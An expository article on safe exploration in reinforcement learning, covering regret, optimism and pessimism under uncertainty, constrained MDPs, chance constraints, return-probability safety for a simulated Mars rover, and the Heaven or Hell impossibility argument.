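# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning without a mentor or demonstrations

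## Why learning by trial and error can do permanent harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Nobody gives it the right answers in advance, so it has to explore, which means trying actions to learn what they lead to. Safe exploration research is about how an agent can explore when some of the possible outcomes are permanent.

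Learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter is a standard example. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* how a human novice does it. The pilot spins the blades up slowly until the helicopter barely lifts off, puts it straight back down, and repeats this a few times. While trying out the roll, pitch and yaw controls, the pilot stays low enough that shutting the helicopter down would still land it safely. Exploration algorithms have no such caution built in. Abbeel and Ng point out in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that some well-known ones deliberately drive a system towards the states that its model describes worst, which on an autonomous helicopter may well end in a crash. The agent needs to learn which control inputs are ruinous, and it is difficult to do so without trying them.

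### States, policies and regret

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving between states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the helicopter, a state would include position, speed and tilt, and an action would be a setting of the controls. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The horizon, T, is the number of steps over which the agent's performance counts.

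A contextual bandit is a simpler model in which the agent sees an input, chooses an action and receives a reward, but the action does not affect later inputs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news website that picks a headline for each new visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. The input would be information about the visitor. The site never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline. An investor, by contrast, can look up how every stock did that day, including the ones she didn't buy, so she doesn't need to buy a stock just to learn about it.

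Regret is the reward a reference policy, usually the best one, would have earned, minus the reward the agent earned while learning. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example with two actions. The fixed action always gives a reward of 1/2. The gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 3/4, and the best policy is always to gamble. An agent that always takes the fixed action loses 1/4 per step on average, so its regret is 250 after 1,000 steps and 2,500 after 10,000. This regret is linear in the number of steps, T. If the agent instead takes the fixed action only √T times, its regret is 25 after 10,000 steps and 250 after a million, and its average loss per step falls from 0.0025 to 0.00025. Regret is called sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so that the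 average loss per step goes to zero. Most theoretical work aims to prove that regret is sublinear.

### Optimism under uncertainty

A naive agent tries each action once and from then on takes whichever has the better average reward so far. With probability 1/4, the gamble gives no reward on its one trial. The agent then estimates the gamble's value at 0 and the fixed action's at 1/2, so it never tries the gamble again to correct the mistake, and its regret grows linearly with the number of steps.

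An agent can correct this problem by tracking how much evidence supports each average. A confidence interval is a range around an observed average that contains the true average with a stated probability. Foster and Rakhlin use intervals that extend √(2 ln(2KT²/δ)/n) to either side, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, K is the number of actions, T is the total number of steps, and δ is the probability that any of the intervals is ever wrong. Quadrupling the number of trials halves this distance. With two actions, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, it is 0.21 after 1,000 trials and 0.11 after 4,000.

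Optimism under uncertainty means assuming each action is as good as the evidence allows. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the general principle as finding all the environments consistent with the data and basing the next decision on the most favourable one. In the two-action example, this means choosing the action whose interval has the higher upper end, a rule known as the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. An untried action is therefore treated as good until there is evidence that it is bad.

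In the unlucky start described earlier, the gamble gave a reward of 0 on its only trial. After one trial of each action, the intervals extend 6.75 to either side, so the upper ends are 7.25 for the fixed action and 6.75 for the gamble. Both are far above 1, the largest possible reward, because the agent learns almost nothing from one trial. The agent takes the fixed action once more. That action's interval shrinks, its upper end drops to 5.28, and the agent returns to the gamble at the fourth step.

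The mistake can also last for only a limited number of trials, provided the intervals are correct. The upper end of the gamble's interval then never falls below the gamble's true average of 3/4, so the agent can choose the fixed action only while 1/2 plus that action's uncertainty is at least 3/4. This is no longer possible after at most 730 trials of the fixed action. The regret over 10,000 steps is therefore at most about 183, compared with 2,500 for the naive agent that got stuck. Over a million steps, the limit rises only to 1,025 trials, or a regret of about 256.

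All of this depends on a mistaken trial doing little harm. Foster and Rakhlin assume rewards between 0 and 1, and their proof counts the first trial of each action as a loss of 1. If the fixed action instead gives a reward of minus one million, an optimistic agent with no data still tries it once, because it can't yet distinguish that action from the gamble. Even 10,000 steps of perfect behaviour earn only about 7,500. The regret is still sublinear, because a single loss of a million adds almost nothing to the average when T is large enough, but that is little help to someone with a real helicopter and a limited budget.

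A catastrophe is an error that no later good behaviour can make up for. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with regret guarantees assume no error is catastrophic, and essentially work by trying every possible behaviour. In bandit problems, this means assuming that rewards are bounded. Liaw and Plaut (2025) drop this assumption in *Learning When Not to Learn* and allow an action's reward to be arbitrarily negative.

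### Resets and reachability

In an MDP, bounding the rewards does not limit the harm from a single mistake, because an action also determines which state the agent reaches next. For example, a state with reward 0 and no exit is a trap, and an agent that enters it loses all the reward it would have received from then on. If the best policy receives 3/4 per step, one wrong move at the start leads to a regret of 3T/4 over T steps, which is linear in T even though no reward is below 0.

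Theorists usually rule out permanent harm in one of two ways. The first is to assume periodic resets, which divide the interaction into episodes and start each one afresh however badly the last one ended. In Foster and Rakhlin's "combination lock", for example, the agent moves along a chain of states and chooses between two actions at each. One action moves it forward, the other ends its chances for that episode, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. For a chain of 20 steps, an agent that picks actions at random needs about a million episodes to reach the end once. Foster and Rakhlin use this to show that random exploration is hopelessly slow and that an agent should explore more deliberately. But the example also assumes that the agent can fail a million times without lasting harm.

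The other assumption is reachability, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. Much of the literature calls this "ergodicity" or a "communicating MDP". An agent that reaches a bad state can then always get back, so it makes sense for it to seek out the unfamiliar. The R-MAX algorithm, for instance, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition that the agent does not yet know well, which extends optimism from bandits to MDPs.

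Board games and simulators satisfy the reset assumption exactly, but physical systems often do not. A crashed helicopter cannot take off again on its own, but its owner can repair it, so a reset is possible though expensive. After a fatal car crash or a fatal surgical error, no reset is possible. Moldovan and Abbeel, in a workshop paper also called *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, add the example of a crawler robot that gets stuck in rubble while exploring an earthquake site.

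Moldovan and Abbeel's fullest example, in their 2012 paper, is a Mars rover. They model the Mars Science Laboratory, which can stand on slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb only about 5 degrees without slipping, so it may be unable to return from a steep descent. They simulated 15,000 steps of exploration on a 2 km by 1 km stretch of real Martian terrain. The explorer that didn't account for this risk promptly got stuck in a crater. It also learned less. The uncertainty in its map (measured as entropy) fell by 3,214, compared with 7,680 for an explorer that had to keep a 98% chance of being able to return to its starting point. This is one simulated site, and the size of the gap surely depends on the terrain, but the result suggests that when the reachability assumption is false, an algorithm that relies on it can explore less effectively than a more cautious one.

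Moldovan and Abbeel note that researchers tend to present the assumption that every state is reachable as a harmless technicality. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) compare it with the assumption that noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise has a different shape, but one that relies on every state being reachable may fail catastrophically when a state is not, because the assumption allowed its designers to ignore catastrophic failure. This seems right, and Cohen and colleagues support it by proving that, under a fairly mild condition on the environment, an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment is eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

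The definition of regret can also contain the same assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points to results that compare the agent with the reference policy only on the states the agent has reached. By that measure, an agent in a trap has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Regret reflects the harm of a catastrophe only if the agent and the reference policy start from the same state and then each follow their own path.

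### Pessimism, and learning about an action without taking it

The alternative is pessimism under uncertainty, which means judging each action by the worst outcome consistent with the evidence. The agent assumes an untried action is bad until evidence shows otherwise. As Liaw and Plaut put it, the agent should prefer inaction to a risky action when the evidence is insufficient.

Pessimism can also cause large regret, as the two-action example shows. Suppose the agent already knows that the fixed action gives a reward of 1/2. The untried gamble might be worth 0, so a purely pessimistic agent stays safe by never trying it, and learns nothing. Its regret after 10,000 steps is 2,500, the same as that of the naive agent that got stuck. That regret would have been well worth accepting if the untried action had been ruinous, but the agent cannot tell the two situations apart. To do better, it needs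 evidence about an action from some source other than trying it.

The novice pilot can learn something about a hover at one metre from a hover at half a metre. The most common way to express this mathematically is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. Its values at any two inputs can differ by at most L, the Lipschitz constant, times the distance between them. Suppose that a flight in a wind of 4 metres per second earned a reward of 1, and that L is 0.5 per metre per second. Then a flight at 6 metres per second will earn at least 0, and one at 10 will earn at least −2. If the reward of 1 was an average, uncertain by 0.21, the agent subtracts that as well and can still count on at least 0.29 at 5 metres per second. It can accept that flight, then use the result to judge slightly stronger winds.

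Moldovan and Abbeel make a related point about their own method, which uses probabilities instead of a Lipschitz constant. Researchers usually treat the uncertainty about each state as independent of the uncertainty about the others because this simplifies computation. But then an agent that visits one state learns nothing about its neighbours, so it cannot recognise bad states in time to avoid them.

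Any inference of this kind is only as reliable as its assumption. In the wind example, the agent has to know L, or at least an upper bound on it. If it assumes L is 0.5 when it is really 5, it may judge a dangerous flight to be safe. Some dangers also appear abruptly. The ground one metre before a cliff edge is much like the ground ten metres before it, but one metre past the edge there is a drop.

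Mentors and demonstrations are two other sources of evidence, both from outside the agent. A mentor is a person or system that the agent can ask, while it is learning, what to do in the current state. A demonstration is a record of somebody performing the task, such as the expert flights that Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) used to teach helicopters difficult aerobatic manoeuvres. Either may be unavailable, because experts are expensive or because there are far more deployed systems than people to supervise them. A mentor's answer may also come too late. On Mars, a signal delay of 16.6 minutes gives a rover at top speed time to drive about 20 metres before new instructions arrive.

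## What it means for exploration to be safe

An agent with no mentor has to decide which risks to take, so it needs an exact definition of safety. Researchers use several definitions, and the same behaviour can be safe under one and unsafe under another. Liaw and Plaut distinguish two general approaches. Some researchers add a constraint that the agent must satisfy while it collects reward. Others keep a single objective but penalize catastrophes so heavily that no agent can do well without avoiding them.

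### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP is an MDP in which actions have costs as well as rewards, and the agent must keep the costs within a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe the most popular version in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

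Here c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, d is the limit, and E is the average over possible episodes. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the sum is roughly the number of steps the agent spends in unsafe states.

This version is popular partly because costs add up the same way rewards do. An algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, solve the resulting ordinary MDP, and adjust the multiple until the cost is within the limit.

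A limit on average cost can permit rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose the limit is 1 per episode. One delivery robot gets a scratch with a cost of 1 in every episode, and another has a 1% chance per episode of a crash with a cost of 100. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both are within the limit. After 1,000 episodes, the first robot has 1,000 scratches, while the chance that the second has crashed at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. If a crash destroys the robot, there are no later episodes to average it against. *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley thesis, makes the broader point that when an agent plans without restarts, the law of large numbers does not apply and expected return is the wrong objective.

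A larger penalty for crashes reduces the risk. With a penalty of 10,000, the limit allows a crash probability of only 0.01% per episode, or about a 9.5% chance of at least one crash over 1,000 episodes. But the designer then has to account for the robot's whole working life when choosing the penalty.

Another problem is that the limit applies to a single policy, and an agent goes through many policies while it learns. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that are safe during training from those that are safe only once the policy has settled, and most algorithms for expected-cost limits belong to the second group. An agent using one of these could crash hundreds of times in training and still end up with a policy that satisfies the limit.

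### A safety threshold at every step

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) use a stricter definition in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. Let g(s) measure how safe state s is, and let h be the lowest acceptable value, called the safety threshold. The agent must satisfy

P(g(sₜ) ≥ h for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

In their Mars example, g is minus the tangent of the ground's slope, and h is about −0.55, which corresponds to a slope of 29 degrees. A 20-degree slope is safe because its value, −0.36, is above h, while a 35-degree slope, at −0.70, is too steep. About a sixth of the terrain in their simulation is too steep. The rover has to estimate the slopes from noisy measurements. With δ = 0.05, it has at least a 95% chance of never entering a square that is too steep, however long it explores.

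A fixed 5% risk of a mistake can cover an unlimited number of steps because the rover is uncertain only about the slopes. Murali and colleagues assume that it can predict exactly where each move will take it. The rover computes confidence intervals for the slopes that have a 95% probability of all being correct, and visits only squares that these intervals show to be safe. It therefore never makes a mistake unless an interval is wrong. In that case it may make one at any point, but a longer run doesn't raise the risk above 5%.

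Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) brought this kind of definition to MDPs in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. The threshold alone is not enough, because a gentle slope may lie at the bottom of a pit. They therefore also require that the agent can reach each new state through safe states and can return from it to states it already knew to be safe, a property they call returnability. Algorithms that enforce the threshold start from a safe seed, a set of states known beforehand to be safe, and expand outward.

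### Per-step and whole-run guarantees

If the outcome of a move is random, risk accumulates with each step. A rover with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step would probably be lost within 1,000 steps, because its chance of surviving them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Control engineers therefore distinguish a stagewise chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation at the next step, from a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of any violation during the whole run:

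P(sₜ is unsafe for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ

By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Keeping the risk at each step below 0.005% therefore keeps the risk over 1,000 steps below 5%.

Using Boole's inequality to bound the risk of a violation by the sum of the per-step probabilities can be far too cautious when violations come in clusters. Suppose that 1% of runs spend 100 steps on unsafe loose ground, and that all other steps are safe. The probability that a run has a violation is 1%, but the per-step probabilities add up to 1, the expected number of unsafe steps, so the inequality only gives an upper bound of 100%.

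The same problem affects attempts to turn a whole-run limit into an expected-cost limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each unsafe step a cost slightly below 1 and each safe step a tiny credit. For a run of 1,000 steps and a 5% risk limit, the cost is 0.99995 and the credit is 0.00005. The expected total cost is then at most zero exactly when the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.05, which guarantees that the probability of any violation is at most 5%. However, this test also rejects some policies that meet the risk limit. The policy that visits the loose ground fails because its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, even though its risk is only 1%.

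*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) gives an exact way to convert a limit on the probability of a violation during a run into a limit on expected cost. It adds a flag to the state that records whether a violation has already happened, and assigns a cost of 1 to the first violation only. Each run then has a total cost of 0 or 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of a violation. Constrained MDPs can therefore express a whole-run guarantee. The two delivery robots looked equally safe because the limit averaged costs within each episode and measured crashes and scratches on the same scale.

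Cordiano and colleagues also show that in a run with no end, the probability that the first violation happens at step t has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total over all steps stays below the limit. A constant risk of 0.1% per step makes an eventual violation certain. A learner can still run some risky trials as long as it stops needing them. For example, an agent that makes 50 experiments with a 0.1% risk each, and then keeps to behaviour that carries no risk, has a total risk of just under 5%.

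### A way home

Moldovan and Abbeel define exploration as safe if the agent can still return to where it started with probability at least δ, a safety level the user chooses. They don't require certainty because almost any physical system has a small chance of breaking whatever it does. Here δ is the probability of success, so 0.98 is strict, whereas in the threshold definition δ is the probability of failure.

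The agent starts at a home state, s₀, and follows an exploration policy, πₒ, until a recall time, τ, when somebody calls it back, perhaps because fuel is running low. It then switches to a return policy, πᵣ. The agent is unsure how its environment works, so it has a belief, β, which assigns a probability to each possible MDP. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is some return policy πᵣ for which

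Eᵦ[P(the agent reaches s₀ by following πₒ until τ and then πᵣ)] ≥ δ

The probability P covers chance events within one MDP, and Eᵦ averages over the MDPs that the agent considers possible.

Moldovan and Abbeel give counter-examples to three simpler definitions than this one. The most obvious is a list of forbidden states and actions. In their counter-example to it, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One then alternates between two actions and is safe at a level of 0.8. The other keeps repeating a third action and is certain to end up in a trap. Neither the shared state nor the shared action is safe or unsafe in itself, because the outcome depends on what the agent does next and how often.

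A state can't always be labelled safe or unsafe, because the total risk can depend on how many times the agent visits it. Suppose a rover has a 1% chance of falling each time it crosses a ledge. One round trip succeeds with probability 98.01%, which satisfies a safety level of 0.98, but two round trips succeed with probability 96.06%, which does not. Turchetta and colleagues can use sets of safe states because they assume that the agent knows the exact result of every move, so crossing a safe square repeatedly adds no risk.

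The definition requires a single return policy that works well across the whole belief. Another simpler definition would require only that a way back exists in each possible MDP, even if it differs between them. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent that can leave home for a state from which the way back is either up or left, with equal probability. The agent doesn't know which, so if the wrong choice is fatal, its chance of getting home is 50%, even though a way back exists in both cases.

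Averaging the possible MDPs into one and checking whether that is safe can overstate safety, because the average MDP treats an unknown but fixed fact as if it were decided at random on every attempt. Suppose a rover is at the bottom of a slope that it can either always climb or never climb, with equal probability. In the average MDP, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 99.9%. In reality, if the first attempt fails, so will the other nine, and the rover's chance of getting out is 50%.

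### Computing a safe policy

The definition is hard to apply exactly. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for every case would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known. Their proof uses 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition requires at least one of three alternatives to be true. They turn each condition into a stage of a route home. At each stage the agent can go through any of three states, one for each alternative, and it can leave a state only if its alternative is true. The agent's belief gives every combination of values equal probability, so the agent has some chance of getting home if and only if some combination satisfies every condition. With 50 variables, there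 are more than 10¹⁵ combinations.

Moldovan and Abbeel get around this with a lower bound on the probability of return. They do use the average MDP, but subtract a penalty for uncertainty about each transition. The correction term for taking action a in state s is

σ(s, a) = Σₛ′ Eᵦ[min(0, P(s′|s, a) − p(s′|s, a))]

where P(s′|s, a) is the uncertain probability of moving to state s′ and p(s′|s, a) is its average under the belief. The term is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected value never exceeds the true probability of return. A policy that passes the corrected test is therefore safe, although some safe policies fail it.

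Suppose the rover can either always climb a slope, with probability q, or never climb it. The correction is then −2q(1 − q), which is −0.18 at q = 0.9. If v is the corrected value of trying until it works, then v = 0.9 + 0.1v − 0.18, which gives v = 0.8. The true probability is 0.9, and the uncorrected average gives 1. The corrected value therefore implies an estimated 20% chance of failure, double the true 10%. At q = 0.5, the estimated chance of failure is also double the true one, 100% instead of 50%, so the rover stays away.

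The algorithm then has two steps:

1. For every state, find the best return policy and a lower bound on its chance of reaching home. This is an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for getting home and the correction term as a penalty along the way.
2. Find the exploration policy with the highest reward plus exploration bonus, subject to the return probability staying above δ. This is a constrained MDP, in which the values from the first step serve as the safety measure.

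The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.999 the agent plans for an average of about 1,000 steps. It takes one action, updates its belief with what it observes, and repeats. The solution to the constrained problem often mixes several actions at random, which made the agent wander in early tests. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have it choose the safest action in the mix.

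Replanning weakens the guarantee over a long run. Each new plan has to meet the safety level only from the agent's current position, without counting risks the agent has already survived. In the worst case, an agent that takes a 2% risk in each of 50 successive plans has a 36% chance of surviving them all. Turchetta and colleagues likewise describe the guarantee as holding at every time step.

### Grid worlds and Martian terrain

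Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids in which each square has a random height from 1 to 5. The agent can always move down but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. They compared their method with a version of R-MAX, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar transitions. In this version, the bonus depends on how many unseen squares a move would reveal. In one grid, R-MAX dropped into a hole on its third move. The safe explorer at first avoided moving south-east because it could see no way back, then made the move after seeing more of the map and finding one.

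In another grid, moving east was safe unless one unseen square had one particular height out of five possible ones, so the true chance of being able to return was 80%. At δ = 1 the agent would not go east, although the exploration bonuses there were much higher, but it did go at a lower safety level. On randomly generated grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, explorers with the safety constraint uncovered a larger fraction of the map than those without it.

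In the Martian experiment, the unconstrained rover got stuck in a crater. The experiment also included lower safety levels and the uncorrected average model. The planning times are for a grid of 50 by 100 squares.

| Constraint | Reduction in map uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Return probability of 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| Return probability of 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
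| Return probability of 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| 0.98, using the average model without correction | About as poor as with no constraint | 2.55 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

The failure of the uncorrected model is the most informative result, because it shows that the problem in the counter-example about averages also arises on this terrain, where a nominal 98% safety level gave almost no protection without the correction. In the other rows, lowering the level from 0.98 to 0.70 let the rover learn nearly five times as much, but entropy doesn't measure the rover's value, and few mission planners would accept a 30% chance of losing it. A level of 1 was impossible here.

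The experiment also gave the rover substantial prior knowledge, since its initial belief came from satellite measurements of the same area. Planning was slow, taking 5.86 seconds per step, or about 24 hours for 15,000 steps. Turchetta and colleagues object that the method has to solve a large linear program at every step, which is demanding even for small problems. Their own approach needs less computation because it handles the safety measure separately from where the agent can move. But it assumes that the result of every move is known, while Moldovan and Abbeel set out to handle uncertainty about those results.

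### Regret and survival as objectives

Liaw and Plaut put safety into the reward. In their contextual bandit, the agent sees an input xₜ and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, for a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. Its regret is

Reg(T) = Σₜ (max over y of r(xₜ, y) − r(xₜ, yₜ))

where yₜ is the action it chose and r is the reward. The goal is for expected regret to be sublinear.

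If losses are unbounded, this goal rules out some careless experiments. For example, a trial might lose 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. An agent that runs this trial even once has infinite expected regret, and later good behaviour cannot bring the average down.

A finite bound on expected regret also limits the chance of a disaster, and the limit is lower for larger disasters. Regret in this model is never negative, so if its expected value over 10,000 steps is at most 500, the chance of losing a million or more is at most 500 in a million, or 0.05%. The same bound allows up to a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a loss of 1,000 represents.

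Plaut and colleagues instead make survival itself the objective. Let μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise

Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability already assumes survival up to that point. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and it should go to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues achieve this in some settings with a mentor's help.

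An agent's chance of surviving is the product of its chances of surviving each step, so it can be tiny even when the average risk per step is low. Suppose the risk at each step is 1/√T, where T is the total number of steps, so that the average risk goes to zero as T grows. Regret then grows only as √T, which is good performance by the usual standard. Over 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step, and the expected number of catastrophes, if the agent could carry on after each one, is 100. But the chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is about 10⁻⁴⁴. For survival to become nearly certain, the total risk has to go to zero, not just the average.

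The agent cannot observe these probabilities, only whether a catastrophe has happened. A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. An agent with a 0.3% risk of catastrophe per step still has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. So after 1,000 steps without a catastrophe, an observer can't confidently rule out a risk that would make one about 95% likely over the next 1,000.

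### Harms that each definition leaves out

An expected-cost limit can hide a rare disaster among many low-cost episodes. A whole-run limit prevents this, but it can encourage deliberate failure. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller has to be safe at least 25% of the time. One action has zero cost and is always unsafe, and the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. The lowest-cost policy that meets the limit chooses each action with 50% probability, which gives exactly 25% safety, even though always choosing the second action would give 50%.

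Schmid and colleagues suggest minimising the cost of safe runs only, since saving battery is of no use if the quadcopter crashes. In their simulation of a delivery robot that had to succeed 60% of the time, the standard controller sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy. Their version reduced the average cost of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7. It removes the incentive to save energy by failing, but still allows the robot to fail 40% of the time.

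A threshold on individual states can miss harm that builds up over time. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a stretch exceeds a limit. No single moment has to look unsafe. The designer can add a running average to the state, but has to know beforehand that the average matters.

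Requiring an agent to be able to return home places few limits on what it does along the way. A rover could drive over the rock formation it was sent to study and still get home. It could also take ten years to get back, although Moldovan and Abbeel's method can require a return within a fixed number of steps or combine the return requirement with other limits.

Regret puts all harms and missed opportunities on one scale. An agent that passes up 1,000 chances to earn a reward of 1 has the same regret as one that causes a single loss of 1,000. If the loss is an injury and the missed rewards are deliveries, they are equivalent only because somebody chose those numbers. The survival product doesn't weigh harms against missed rewards, but it also doesn't count injuries that aren't catastrophes, and an agent can often get a perfect score by doing nothing useful.

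All of these definitions also depend on someone having identified the harm in advance. A rover that measures safety by slope can stay within its threshold and still get stuck in soft, flat sand. More slope data would only strengthen its false conclusion that the sand is safe. Its 95% guarantee applies only to slope and does not limit the chance of getting stuck.

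## Why an agent with no prior knowledge cannot explore safely

Even if its reward correctly accounts for every harm, an agent that knows nothing else about its environment has no reliable way to avoid those harms. A problem with a single decision is enough to prove this.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Plaut and colleagues describe an agent with two actions. One leads to a state called Heaven, where the reward is high at every step, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low. The agent can never leave either state, and it has no way to tell which action is which. Hutter used the same example in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, with a reward of 1 per step in heaven and 0 in hell.

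With those rewards, an agent that goes left with probability p has an expected regret over T steps of (1 − p)T in the environment where left leads to Heaven, and pT in the one where right does. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. The best the agent can do is toss a coin, which gives an expected regret of T/2 in both environments. More computing power would not help, because the agent has no data when it makes its only choice.

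Heaven can simply be the state the agent is already in. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version in which one action leaves the agent where it is, with a reward of 1, and the other sends it to a trap with a reward of 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that the actions are swapped. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two. A working robot with two unlabelled switches, one of which destroys it, is in this position.

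A good hint reduces the regret but leaves it linear. If a hint is right 99% of the time, the agent's best option is to follow it, which leads to Hell with probability 1%. The expected regret over T steps is then T/100. The regret is sublinear only if the hint's error rate goes to zero as T grows.

Several independent hints could achieve this if the agent could wait for them. The majority of three such hints is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Even if the agent earns nothing during the three steps it waits, its expected regret over 10,000 steps falls from 100 to about 6, and for a longer run it could wait for more hints. The hints must be independent, though, because three readings from the same miscalibrated sensor are no better than one.

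### Four premises, and four ways to deny them

The proof relies on four premises:

1. Nothing distinguishes the two actions in advance.
2. The result of the choice is permanent.
3. The agent learns only by acting.
4. Regret compares the agent with the best policy in hindsight.

If all four hold, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Any such guarantee therefore requires at least one of them to be false, and it is convenient to classify methods by which ones they drop.

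| Premise | What denying it amounts to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing distinguishes the actions in advance | Prior knowledge, or a known regularity in the environment | A safe seed, a fallback policy, a Lipschitz constant |
| The result is permanent | Resets, or errors the agent can recover from | Simulators, failures that cost little |
| The agent learns only by acting | Information from outside | Mentors, demonstrations |
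| The comparison is with the best policy in hindsight | A weaker standard | Judging the agent only from its current position, or against a mentor |

Many methods appear in more than one row. For example, Plaut and colleagues' agent asks a mentor for help, assumes that similar states call for similar actions, and is judged against the mentor's performance rather than the best possible performance. Their classification has three groups, because they count lenient standards of comparison as a way of assuming that errors are recoverable. It seems better to separate lenient standards from recoverable errors, because a lenient standard improves the robot's score without getting it working again, as a reset would.

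Knowing a regularity is rarely enough by itself. If an agent knows that similar actions have similar rewards but doesn't know the reward of any action, its first action is still risky. Besides a Lipschitz constant, Liaw and Plaut therefore assume that abstaining is always safe and that the agent's existing policy earns a positive reward on the most familiar input. Even under these assumptions, they prove two impossibility theorems about what an abstaining agent can achieve.

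Kosoy concludes that an agent cannot overcome the problem of traps without prior knowledge, but doesn't regard this as a very strong requirement, because if a person can do a task, somebody already has the knowledge. The difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. A designer can write it down as a formal specification, or a human can help while the agent learns. Kosoy finds the second option more attractive because human knowledge is often complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise. Without a mentor, the second option is unavailable, so the designer has to find some part of the knowledge simple enough to write down, such as a list of safe states.

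Prior knowledge can also be wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents on a bandit problem that may have a trap behind a rewarding action. Agents that started with the badly mistaken belief that the world was mostly safe kept choosing that action and had high catastrophe rates. The paper's alternative is an agent that doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and prepares for the worst case. This protects it from a bad prior, but it is cautious even when a prior would have been accurate, and it had substantially higher regret than the other agents when the world was relatively safe.

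Ignorance does less harm when mistakes are not permanent. Hutter's later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* includes an example in which exactly one of N actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent can try again at every step. It makes at most N − 1 errors before it finds the right action, so with 1,000 actions its regret never exceeds 999. Heaven or Hell has only two actions, but regret there has no limit because the agent cannot undo a wrong choice. If Heaven or Hell restarted every 100 steps, an agent would lose at most 100 before it knew which action to choose, and its expected regret would be 50.

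Kosoy notes that when the real task has no resets, training in a simulation helps only if the simulation reflects the physical world closely enough. The agent may still face a Heaven or Hell problem when it first encounters something the simulation left out.

In their paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions directly, but point out that in the real world an agent can ask for help. Information about a danger doesn't have to come from a mentor. It could come from a warning label, or a record of what happened to another robot that pressed the same switch. But the agent needs it before acting, and somebody or something else must have obtained it, often by taking the risk first.

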